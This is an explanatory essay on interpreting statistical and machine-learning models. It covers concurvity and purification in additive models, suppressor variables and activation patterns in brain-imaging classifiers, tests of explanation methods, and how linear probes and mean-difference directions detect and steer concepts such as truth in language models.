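When features are related, several sets of curves can give nearly the same predictions. Statisticians call this concurvity. It occurs when some function of one feature approximately equals a sum of functions of the others:

h₁(x₁) ≈ h₂(x₂) + … + h_q(x_q)

Adding any multiple of h₁ to the first curve and subtracting the same multiple of the other h's from the other curves then barely changes the model's predictions.

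Concurvity can be severe even when the variance inflation factor is low. Suppose that x₂ = x₁² and that x₁ is spread symmetrically around zero. The two features are then uncorrelated, so a linear regression can estimate both coefficients without difficulty. But an additive model could use 3x₁ for the first curve and a flat line for the second, or 3x₁ + 5x₁² for the first and −5x₂ for the second. Both versions make identical predictions, but x₂ appears to have no effect in one and a strong negative effect in the other.

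Zhang and colleagues give a less extreme example with seven simulated features. The outcome depends directly on x₁, x₅ and x₆, but x₅ is the square of x₃ plus a little noise. They fitted neural additive models, in which a small neural network produces each curve. The model using x₁, x₅ and x₆ had a typical error of 0.528 on new data. The error was 0.539 when x₃ replaced x₅, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. This second model has a steep curve for x₃ and none for x₅, but its prediction error gives little reason to reject it.

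One remedy is to penalise models whose curves are correlated. However, if two features are identical, the penalised model arbitrarily keeps one and drops the other. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a stronger penalty made the curves less correlated, but the curves were still related nonlinearly. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several good models instead of one.

*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the part of a curve due to concurvity has no causal or associational meaning. This part can be removed, but the correction also removes what the paper calls the mediated part of the feature's effect. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) suggests that if two fitting procedures disagree about a curve where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished converging. This test is useful when features are unrelated, but under strong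 concurvity both procedures may have converged and still disagree.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The curves a reader sees can depend on the fitting method. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained nine kinds of additive model on ten datasets. The four leading kinds had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

Three models of re-offending, fitted to data on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, had AUCs between 74.2 and 74.5 percent but differed in the effects they showed. A spline model showed a strong effect of race, while a variant of the EBM showed almost none. The spline model also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, but a model that penalises changes in its curves showed no effect of length of stay.

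The EBM variant always grows its next tree on the feature that reduces error the most. If stronger features correlate with race, the model can attribute race's effect to them before it grows a tree on race. The standard EBM takes every feature in turn, so it spreads an effect across related features, and it showed a larger effect of race. Chang and colleagues prefer the standard version for finding possible bias, since no one will investigate an effect that doesn't appear on any graph. This is a good reason for an auditor to use it, but its curve for race may still include effects that belong to other features.

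They also argue that models using fewer features predict worse for small groups. The Florida evidence for this is weak. The variant's error was 6.5 percent higher than the standard EBM's for the 31 Asian defendants, but 2.3 percent lower for the 11 Native Americans. Census data on income support the claim better. On those data, the variant's error was 5 percent higher overall and 19 percent higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

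### Main effects inside interactions

Pairwise interactions create another ambiguity, even when the features are independent. Let x₁ and x₂ be the results of two fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the model be f = x₁x₂, which equals 1 only if both coins show 1. The table gives three ways to split f into a constant, two main effects and an interaction.

| Split | Constant | Change in each main effect from 0 to 1 | Interaction if both are 0 | Interaction if they differ | Interaction if both are 1 |
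|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large main effects | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Purified | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

All three splits make the same predictions, and a fitting procedure could produce any of them. Neither coin appears to matter by itself in the interaction-only split, but each appears to matter a great deal in the split with large main effects, where the interaction is never positive.

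Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, resolve the ambiguity with a rule. An interaction should contain only what no sum of one-feature curves can reproduce. This is the functional ANOVA decomposition, and it requires the average of every row and column of the interaction table to be zero. For the coins, it gives

x₁x₂ = 1/4 + (x₁ − 1/2)/2 + (x₂ − 1/2)/2 + (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2)

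Their algorithm, called purification, gets there by moving averages out of the table. Starting from the interaction-only split:

1. The row for x₁ = 0 contains 0 and 0, and the row for x₁ = 1 contains 0 and 1. Their averages are 0 and 1/2. Subtract them from the rows and add them to the curve for x₁.
2. The columns now average −1/4 and 1/4. Subtract these averages and add them to the curve for x₂.
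3. The curve for x₁ averages 1/4. Move that amount into the constant.

The result is the purified split. When features are related, correcting the columns moves the row averages away from zero, so the algorithm repeats the first two steps until every average is close to zero.

The averages depend on how often each combination occurs, so the purified main effects can change even when the function x₁x₂ does not. If the coins are independent but each comes up 1 on 90 percent of flips, each coin's purified main effect is 0.9 instead of 0.5. If each comes up 1 on 10 percent of flips, it is 0.1.

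The product of two normal features from the previous section behaves similarly. The purified main effect of x₁ is zero if the features are uncorrelated and about 0.49(x₁² − 1) if their correlation is 0.8. For the correlated features, the PD curve was flat and the ALE curve was 0.4(x₁² − 1), so purification gives a third curve for the same model and data.

Lengerich and colleagues think purification should use the true distribution of the features, but this is seldom known. They tried weighting all combinations of feature values equally, weighting them by their frequency in the training data, and a mixture of the two. Equal weighting gives combinations that never occur the same weight as common ones, which brings back the problem of extrapolation.

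Purification can have large effects on real models. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict California house prices, and the interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification corrected this by moving the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco into the main effects. EBMs have less to purify because they fit the main effects first, but purification still noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, in an EBM-type model of deaths in intensive care.

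Purified curves can also be more jagged than the originals. Purification doesn't change the predictions, so the extra noise must already have been in the interaction tables, where a heat map makes it harder to see.

### Jumps

A jump in a curve may reflect a real difference between patients, the way someone prepared the data, or an error in the model. Chang and colleagues found that an EBM's predicted risk of death in intensive care dropped sharply where a measure of how well the lungs supply oxygen to the blood reached 332. Doctors usually don't take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The spline model could not bend sharply enough to show the drop, so its curve was distorted between 300 and 600.

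The same EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. In another experiment, they kept the real patients' features but replaced the outcomes with ones generated from a smooth spline model. The tree-based models still learned a drop at 175 and an abrupt jump at 225, though the true curve had neither. At least some of the original dips could come from the fitting method rather than from treatment.

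Chang and colleagues nevertheless recommend tree-based GAMs, partly because they recover true patterns better. The EBM's advantage is small. Its worst-case scores for recovering known curves averaged 38 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 35 for splines.

### Uncertainty bands

An uncertainty band could help a reader decide whether to take a jump seriously. An EBM's final curves are averages over models trained on different subsamples of the data (*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, 2025), and the spread of those models gives a rough band. Caruana and colleagues drew bars of one standard deviation from 100 resampled models, but noted that this kind of resampling understates the variance of complex models.

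Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* that resampling can produce unreliable intervals. They simulated additive data with known curves and calculated 95 percent intervals for the whole model from 250 resamples. The intervals contained the true value only 29 percent of the time with 5 features and 51 percent with 20.

One alternative fitting method averages the trees instead of adding them up. The fitted curves then converge to a form of regression whose errors are approximately normal with a known variance. The method's intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time and took 3 seconds to compute with 5 features, compared with 26 for resampling. But they were nearly seven times as wide, and the model's predictions were less accurate (a typical error of 0.66 against 0.51).

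These bands describe how much a curve would change if someone trained the same kind of model on new data. They do not cover the differences between fitting methods that Chang and colleagues found. Fang and colleagues' theory also assumes that no two features are nearly interchangeable, which excludes the worst cases of concurvity.

### Editing the curves

A GAM's curves are the model, so editing a curve directly changes the predictions. Editing is tempting when a curve looks wrong. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which uses EBMs, notes that an accurate and transparent model may still give explanations that expert knowledge does not support.

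Hsiao and colleagues edited an EBM that predicts where the ground spread sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely, but the model lowered the predicted risk where groundwater was less than 0.7 metres deep. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had spread at 2 of them. They replaced the curve with a smooth one that falls steadily with depth, fitted to the parts of the original that agreed with physics. They also edited the curves for shaking and distance to a river, and parts of the three interaction tables for these features.

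| Test result | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The edits corrected 56 test predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. At one site close to a river, strong shaking had not made the ground spread. The original model predicted this correctly, with the interaction between distance and shaking contributing −3.7 to the score. In the edited model the same interaction contributed +3.2, and the prediction was wrong. Hsiao and colleagues defend the edited model because the way it makes predictions agrees with physics. They suggest that the original model used the available features to compensate for missing information such as soil type.

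The edits to the interactions also make the main curves harder to read. To replace parts of an interaction table, Hsiao and colleagues added the two edited main curves together and rescaled the sum. Under the functional ANOVA definition, such a sum contains no interaction. So the tables now contain some of the effect of groundwater, and the edited groundwater curve does not show all of it.

In the pneumonia case, researchers had a known reason to overrule the data. The model was meant to guide admission, but the recorded deaths reflected care that patients sent home would not receive. Hsiao and colleagues have only a plausible guess about soil to justify their edit. Their edited model might do better in another earthquake, where soil and groundwater could be related differently, but they tested it only on sites from Christchurch.

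## Why do features unrelated to the outcome get large weights?

Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age, and blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people. Age alone then doesn't help diagnose the disease. But a regression on both features gives age a negative weight, because subtracting the part of blood pressure due to age makes the effect of the disease easier to see. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example of a suppressor, a feature that helps only by cancelling noise in another.

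Someone who concluded from the negative weight that age protects against the disease would be wrong, even if the model were linear, correct and estimated from unlimited data.

### How a suppressor works

The simplest case has two features:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the signal to be predicted and d is noise unrelated to it. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals s exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The two weights are equally large, although x₂ contains no signal.

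The weight on x₂ is correct by the definition in the first section. Among cases with the same x₁, those with x₂ one unit higher have s one unit lower. For example, if x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 3, s must be 2. Without x₁, x₂ gives no information about s. Causal researchers call x₁ a collider because s and d both affect it. Two unrelated causes of a collider become related among cases where the collider has the same value. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes suppression and this collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

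### A classifier with two sensors

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a less tidy example. Two sensors record brain activity under two conditions, such as imagining moving the left or right hand. The average readings (x₁, x₂) are (1.5, 0) in one condition and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so only the first sensor responds to the difference. Within each condition, the readings are normally distributed, with variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30.

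For such data, linear discriminant analysis gives the best possible classifier. Its weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ times the difference between the two averages, which is (3, 0):

w = Σ⁻¹ (3, 0) = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / (1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30²) = (7.1, 14.3)

Only the ratio of the weights matters for classification, so we can write them as 1 and 2. The sensor with no information about the condition gets twice the weight of the other.

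This happens because x₁ and x₂ have a negative covariance within a condition. When x₂ rises by 1, x₁ falls by 0.30/0.15 = 2 on average. Adding 2x₂ to x₁ therefore removes all the noise in x₁ that x₂ can predict, and the noise variance drops from 1.02 to 0.42.

| Score | Correlation with the condition |
|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 0.83 |
| x₂ alone | 0.04 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 0.92 |

The true correlation for x₂ is zero, and the 0.04 is chance variation in the sample.

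The ratio of 1 to 2 exaggerates the role of x₂ because the sensors' readings have different spreads. Over both conditions together, x₁ has a standard deviation of 1.81 and x₂ of 0.39, so multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives 1.81 and 0.77. With only two features, a suppressor's standardised weight is always smaller in magnitude, because it equals the other feature's standardised weight multiplied by the negative of their correlation.

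With more features, this limit disappears. Suppose that ten sensors each record s + d plus independent noise, and an eleventh records only d. If s, d and each noise term have variance 1, the best weights are 0.09 for each of the ten sensors and −0.91 for the eleventh. Even after each weight is multiplied by its sensor's standard deviation, the weight of the eleventh sensor, which records none of s, is nearly six times as large in magnitude as any other.

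### Forward and backward models

Haufe and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing two directions of modelling. A forward model describes how a signal produces the measurements, and a backward model recovers the signal from them:

forward: xⱼ = aⱼs + noise, for each feature j

backward: estimate of s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_q x_q

Each aⱼ measures how strongly the signal appears in feature j. A surgeon who needs to know which brain tissue serves a function needs the a's. The w's are what matter to the designer of a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, because the device only has to estimate s accurately. Regressions and classifiers that predict a signal from measurements are backward models, and their weights depend on the noise as well as the signal.

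For a linear model f, there is a simple way to get from one to the other. Write each feature as a multiple of the model's output plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with that output:

xⱼ = aⱼ f(x) + eⱼ

Taking the covariance of both sides with f(x) removes the remainder:

Cov(xⱼ, f(x)) = aⱼ Var(f(x))

The variance of f(x) is the same for every feature, so the a's are proportional to Cov(xⱼ, f(x)). This list of covariances is the activation pattern. An analyst can compute it by multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights. For the two sensors, this gives

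1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.42

−0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

or (1, 0) after rescaling, which correctly shows that only the first sensor responds to the condition. (Using the covariance over both conditions together changes 0.42 to 2.67 but leaves the zero as it is.)

In the two-feature example, f = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the pattern is 1.4 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂, the same as the slopes of the marginal plots. If xⱼ and f(x) are jointly normal with mean 0, the height of the marginal plot at xⱼ = v is

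Cov(xⱼ, f(x)) / Var(xⱼ) × v

A standardised feature has a variance of 1, so the slope equals the covariance. In other units the two differ, because measuring a feature in a smaller unit increases the covariance and reduces the slope.

The same formula can have very different patterns in different populations:

| Correlation between x₁ and x₂ | Coefficients | Pattern for x₁ | Pattern for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
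| 0 | 3 and −2 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 3 and −2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 2/3 | 3 and −2 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 3 and −2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

At a correlation of 2/3, x₂ is a pure suppressor, with a coefficient of −2 but no correlation with the output. A pattern therefore describes a model together with a population, and a report should state which population it used.

### Maps of the brain

Neuroscientists often train a linear classifier on many sensors and draw its weights as a map of the brain or scalp. Haufe and colleagues tested how well such maps locate a known signal. They simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements from 64 sensors in an 8-by-8 grid. The signal made up 10 percent of the data and appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the signal made up 60 percent and appeared in the upper left and upper right corners. The remaining 30 percent was other noise.

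| Map | Correlation with the true signal map |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights with a lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights with a ridge penalty | 0.76 |
| Each sensor's correlation with the class | 0.87 |
| Each sensor's covariance with the class | 0.96–0.99 |
| Activation patterns of the three models | 0.96–0.99 |

All three sets of weights were large in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights hardly changed from one dataset to the next, so a significance test or a replication would have confirmed them. The lasso did not solve the problem, because a sparse model must still include the suppressors to predict well.

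The plain covariance with the class did as well as the patterns, and for least squares the two are the same apart from scale. Least-squares weights are Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, y), so multiplying them by Σ gives Cov(x, y), the covariance of each feature with the outcome. An analyst could therefore compute the pattern without fitting a model, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge. The pattern adds something when the model has a penalty or a different loss function, or when an auditor has the model and its inputs but not the outcomes.

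The true map is unknown for real recordings, but we can partly check the results using physics. Electrical activity at one place in the brain spreads through the head in a known way and produces a smooth map on the scalp. Haufe and colleagues extracted five components of the alpha rhythm from 59 electrodes on a person resting with closed eyes. A single source in the brain explained each activation pattern almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the correlations for the weights were only 0.27 to 0.56. The weights were largest over the centre of the head even for components that came from the back.

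Many brain-imaging studies now transform their weights this way. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial on recordings of the brain's magnetic field, multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix and projects the result onto the scalp. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) describes doing this for a separate classifier at each moment of a trial, producing a series of maps.

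Other studies predict behaviour from the strength of connections between brain regions. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* gives a realistic reason to expect suppressors in such data. If one connection measures cognition minus head motion and another measures only head motion, the best model of cognition gives both a weight of 1. The study computes a 419-by-419 matrix of transformed values for each behaviour instead of interpreting the weights. A positive value means that a stronger connection goes with a higher prediction. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* averages such matrices over 40 splits of the data.

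### Do large weights usually mislead?

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, replied that the examples of Haufe and colleagues were specific cases with a weak signal. They took five minutes of resting activity from 38 electrodes inside the skull of a patient with epilepsy, divided it into trials of two imaginary conditions, and added an artificial signal to one condition. They varied the signal's strength from 1 to 8 times the noise and the number of electrodes carrying it from 2 to 38, which gave 285 combinations. For each combination, they trained both a support vector machine (a common linear classifier) and a sparse method that selects whole electrodes.

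Both methods sometimes gave weight to electrodes without the added signal, mainly when the signal was weak, but these electrodes rarely ranked among the top ten. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives, but when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted to show where conditions differ, but concede that it is hard to tell whether this holds for a given dataset.

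Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda's result is useful evidence that suppressors need not dominate a map. It is less reassuring about datasets with a strong distractor, because suppression depends on how the noise is correlated across sensors, which they did not vary. A strong signal doesn't guarantee that suppressors get small weights either. If the averages of the two sensors above were (15, 0) and (−15, 0), the best weights would still be in the ratio 1 to 2. They also estimate that many real recordings of this type have a weak signal.

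### What the pattern leaves out

A model can depend on a feature whose entry in the pattern is zero. With weights of 1 and −1, raising x₂ by one unit while x₁ stays fixed lowers the prediction by 1. If the second sensor breaks and outputs only zeros, the prediction becomes s + d, which includes all the noise. An engineer who used the pattern to decide which sensors to maintain would neglect the second sensor.

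If the noise d itself rises by one unit, however, x₁ and x₂ both rise and the prediction stays the same. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a model that removes unwanted variation need not do worse on data without the suppressor. In the example, if d disappears from both features, x₁ − x₂ still equals s. By contrast, a model that relies on a watermark found mainly on images of one class would fail if the watermarks disappeared. A large weight could come from either kind of model.

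The pattern can also highlight features that the model does not use. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions. It examines models whose weights are fixed at zero across large areas of an image. Any pixel in those areas that is correlated with the predictions still gets a nonzero value in the pattern.

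This can bring the suppressor back in the two-sensor example. A very strong ridge penalty pushes the ratio of the weights towards 1 to 0, so the classifier effectively uses only x₁. The pattern is then the covariance of each sensor with x₁, or 3.27 and −0.30. The weights correctly leave out the second sensor, but the pattern gives it a negative value because the classifier's output still contains noise that the two sensors share. Haufe and colleagues warn that a pattern is only as good as the signal the model extracts, and recommend checking prediction accuracy on new data before interpreting the pattern. The tutorial on magnetic recordings gives the same advice.

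Even when the true covariance is zero, its estimate from a finite sample will differ slightly from zero, and with thousands of features some of these errors will be large. A nonzero value also does not show why an association exists. For example, if two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one will also highlight the sensors that record the other.

### Tests of explanation methods

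Suppressors affect many methods besides the reading of weights. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the importance that common methods assign to a suppressor. In its model, the outcome y is 1 or −1, x₁ is y plus noise, and x₂ is only noise, correlated with the noise in x₁. The table shows results calculated from the methods' definitions for one of the paper's settings, with a noise correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5.

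| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, and slope of the PD curve | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Activation pattern | 0.91 | 0 |

The marginal plot for x₂ is flat. Like the pattern, it uses the correlation between the features. LIME fits a linear model around a single case, and SHAP divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values. Both give the suppressor, x₂, a nonzero value. Counterfactual explanations look for the smallest change in the inputs that would reverse a decision. In this setting, they would change x₂ about as much as x₁. Changing x₂ would alter the model's decision but not the real outcome.

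In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) measured the size of the problem. Their benchmark used 8-by-8 images with the same arrangement of signal and distractor as the earlier brain simulation. It had 100 datasets for each of five signal strengths, and each dataset had 800 training and 200 validation images. They trained linear classifiers and scored each explanation method by its AUC, here the chance that a random pixel containing signal gets a higher importance than a random pixel without it.

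Without any signal, every method scored about 0.5, as expected. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but LIME and the two methods based on shuffling features still scored only around 0.6. SHAP and several methods designed for neural networks scored moderately. The activation pattern, two neural-network versions of it and a measure based on the marginal plot scored close to 1. Some methods gave more importance to the upper right corner, which had only the distractor, than to the lower left corner, which had only signal.

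The benchmark shows clearly that users cannot assume a highlighted feature is related to the outcome. It is weaker evidence that the activation pattern explains the model better, because the benchmark defined the correct answer as the pixels where the signal appears, which is exactly what the activation pattern estimates. Shuffling a suppressor makes the classifier less accurate, so a method that measures loss of accuracy correctly highlights the suppressor. The downward slope of the partial dependence plot for x₂ is also correct as a description of the function. Wilming and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on a model can be worth knowing, for example in debugging, but argue that any interpretation must take the training data into account.

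### Nonlinear models

The activation pattern assumes a linear model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend it with a method called PatternLocal. It works on one case at a time:

1. Fit a linear model to the predictions around the case, for example with LIME.
2. Give each case in the training data a weight according to its closeness to the chosen case.
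3. Compute the weighted covariance of each feature with the local linear model's output, and divide by the output's weighted variance.

One example has three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The outcome is positive if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign and negative otherwise. x₃ is a suppressor, which the ideal classifier needs to remove d from the other two features. LIME and similar methods give x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none in a simulation.

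In the accompanying proof, the value for x₃ is exactly zero, but the proof assumes that the features have the same covariances near the chosen case as in the whole dataset. This assumption holds only if the neighbourhood is very wide. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d all have variance 1 and the closeness weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At s₁ = −1 and s₂ = 1, the local linear weights are in the ratio 1, −1, −2. PatternLocal gives 1, −1, −1, which reduces the suppressor's share without removing it. A narrower neighbourhood would describe the model more locally but leave more of the suppressor in the explanation.

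Gjølbye and colleagues also tested the method on 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which simple block shapes determined the class. In some versions the background noise was correlated across pixels, which created suppressors. PatternLocal did better than the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes or when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes and correlated noise, two standard edge-detection filters did as well or better. These filters don't use the model, so a method can score well on this test without explaining the model. PatternLocal also located artificial lesions in brain scans better than LIME in the examples shown, and the edge filters failed on this task.

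The researchers tuned every method's settings against the correct answers. This was fair to the methods but is impossible in practice, because nobody knows the correct answers. PatternLocal also needs enough training data near each case. When it is used on images, each pixel position must have roughly the same meaning in every image, which is reasonable to assume for standardised medical scans but not for ordinary photographs.

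### What would make an explanation correct?

In a 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues argue that these failures all occur because researchers usually invent an explanation method first and look for uses afterwards, without defining what a correct result would be. They propose first finding out what users need to know, then stating it as a formal problem, designing a method to solve it, and testing that method mathematically and on data whose correct explanation is known.

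The paper proposes the statistical association property as a first requirement. A method has this property if it gives nonzero importance only to features that are, on their own, statistically related to the outcome. The paper describes the property as necessary for checking models and data, scientific discovery and choosing interventions. The requirement also applies to simple models, because a linear model or a GAM can give weight to a suppressor.

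The call for definitions is convincing, but this definition suits some questions better than others. The three-feature example of Gjølbye and colleagues is a difficult case. The outcome depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so neither x₁ nor x₂ is related to the outcome by itself. A method with the property would have to give all three features zero importance, yet PatternLocal succeeds in the example because it highlights x₁ and x₂. The 2023 benchmark paper had already noted that in nonlinear problems the useful information may lie only in the dependencies between features.

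The property also conflicts with one of the needs the 2026 paper lists. A developer may want to find features the model does not use and delete them. For the two sensors, a method with the property would give x₂ no importance, but deleting x₂ would lower the correlation with the condition from 0.92 to 0.83, so the weight is the better guide for this developer.

A nonzero weight on sex in a hiring model is harder for a regulator to interpret. It might mean that the model uses sex to predict job performance, or that it is correcting a test score for a difference between men and women that has nothing to do with performance. The activation pattern can help distinguish the two, since in the second case the covariance between sex and the prediction should be close to zero. Even in the second case, a man and a woman with the same test score would get different predictions, and whether that is acceptable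 is a legal and moral question.

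## What does the weight vector of a linear probe show about a language model?

Suppressors also matter to researchers who study language models, because these researchers often fit linear models to the inside of a neural network. A language model represents each token of text (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and every layer of the network changes the list. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A linear probe is a linear model trained to read a concept from these activations. Building one takes four steps:

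1. Collect texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, such as true and false statements.
2. Run the language model on each text and save the activation at a chosen layer and token.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activation.
4. Measure its accuracy on texts left out of the fit.

The probe has one weight for each number in the activation, so its weight vector is a direction in the same space as the activations. A researcher can measure how far an activation lies along that direction, or steer the language model by adding the vector to its activations while it generates text. But the probe is a separate model, and the language model does not use the probe's weights, so calling the weights of a truth probe "the truth direction" can be misleading.

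### Filter and pattern

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, apply the distinction between backward and forward models from brain imaging to probes. They call the probe's weight vector w a filter, and the difference Δ between the two classes' average activations a pattern. As with the two sensors, the filter is proportional to the pattern multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ within each class:

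w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ

Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that, given unlimited data, logistic regression finds the filter if the activations in each class are normally distributed with the same covariance. The filter and pattern coincide when the activations vary equally in all directions, and also when Δ lies along a principal axis of the noise. Fel and colleagues say they coincide only in the first case, which is slightly too strong.

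The two-feature example fits these formulas. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two of the numbers in an activation. Within each class, they each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The concept raises x₁ by 1.4 and x₂ by 0.4 on average. The filter then has the same weights as before, 3 and −2, and the mean difference is the activation pattern from the previous section. The angle between the filter and the mean difference is about 50 degrees. The table compares the two for normally distributed classes of equal size.

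| | Probe weights (3, −2) | Mean difference (1.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases classified correctly | 82% | 73% |
| Distance between class means along the direction | 0.94 | 1.46 |
| Variance of activations along the direction | 0.48 | 1.95 |
| Share of that variance explained by the class | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The probe gains accuracy by using a direction in which activations vary little for reasons unrelated to the concept. Fel and colleagues show that the mean difference instead maximises the product of the last two rows. They tested these two directions, and others between and beyond them, on an image classifier that had learned to recognise birds partly by their backgrounds. Penalising the classifier for using the background worked worst when they represented the background by the most predictive direction, and about equally well with the mean difference and with directions somewhat beyond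 it.

For steering, adding the mean difference, (1.4, 0.4), moves the average case without the concept onto the average case with it. A step along the probe's weights that changes the probe's score by the same amount is (0.78, −0.52), which lowers x₂ although the concept raises it. If a later layer used the sum x₁ + x₂, the mean difference would raise that sum by 1.8 and the step along the weights by only 0.26. If the layer used 3x₁ − 2x₂, as the probe does, the two steps would work equally well. The better direction for steering therefore depends on the language model's later layers and can only be found by experiment.

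### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark ran such an experiment on two of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained some probes on statements that place a city in a country, and others on those statements plus their negations. They then tested the probes' directions on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, which the prompt asked the model to label TRUE or FALSE. They added a direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones, scaling it so that the probe's score moved from its average for one class to its average for the other. An effect of 0 means that the labels did not change, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse.

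| Model and training statements | False to true: logistic | False to true: mean difference | True to false: logistic | True to false: mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 13B, cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 70B, cities | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 70B, cities and negations | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

In the smaller model, the mean difference was far more effective than the logistic weights, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger model, the gap was much narrower, and the logistic weights were slightly better at turning true statements into false ones. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) repeated the mean-difference experiment on the 13B model with negations and obtained 0.88 and 0.98, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97.

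### Detecting and steering other concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models and 144 training texts per concept. To test steering, they gave the steered model ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so one low rating lowers it sharply.

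| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

The mean difference and the probe detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference scores more than twice as high on steering. Both steer far worse than a written request for the concept. There is reason to be cautious about detection scores because counting words (last row) does nearly as well as a probe without using the model's activations. Most of these concepts were evidently easy to recognise from vocabulary.

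These results suggest using logistic weights for detection and mean differences for steering. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested that rule on Llama 3.1 8B in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. It held for deception and recognising high-stakes situations but reversed for sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's false claim. Bajwa and Poesio think the reversal comes partly from the data.

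In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied the same model when the developer's instructions conflicted with the user's, for example over whether to answer in JSON or plain prose. They used the activation just before the response to predict whose instructions the model would follow. The best accuracy was 81 percent for the mean difference, 92 percent for logistic regression, and 97 percent for the mean difference multiplied by the inverse covariance.

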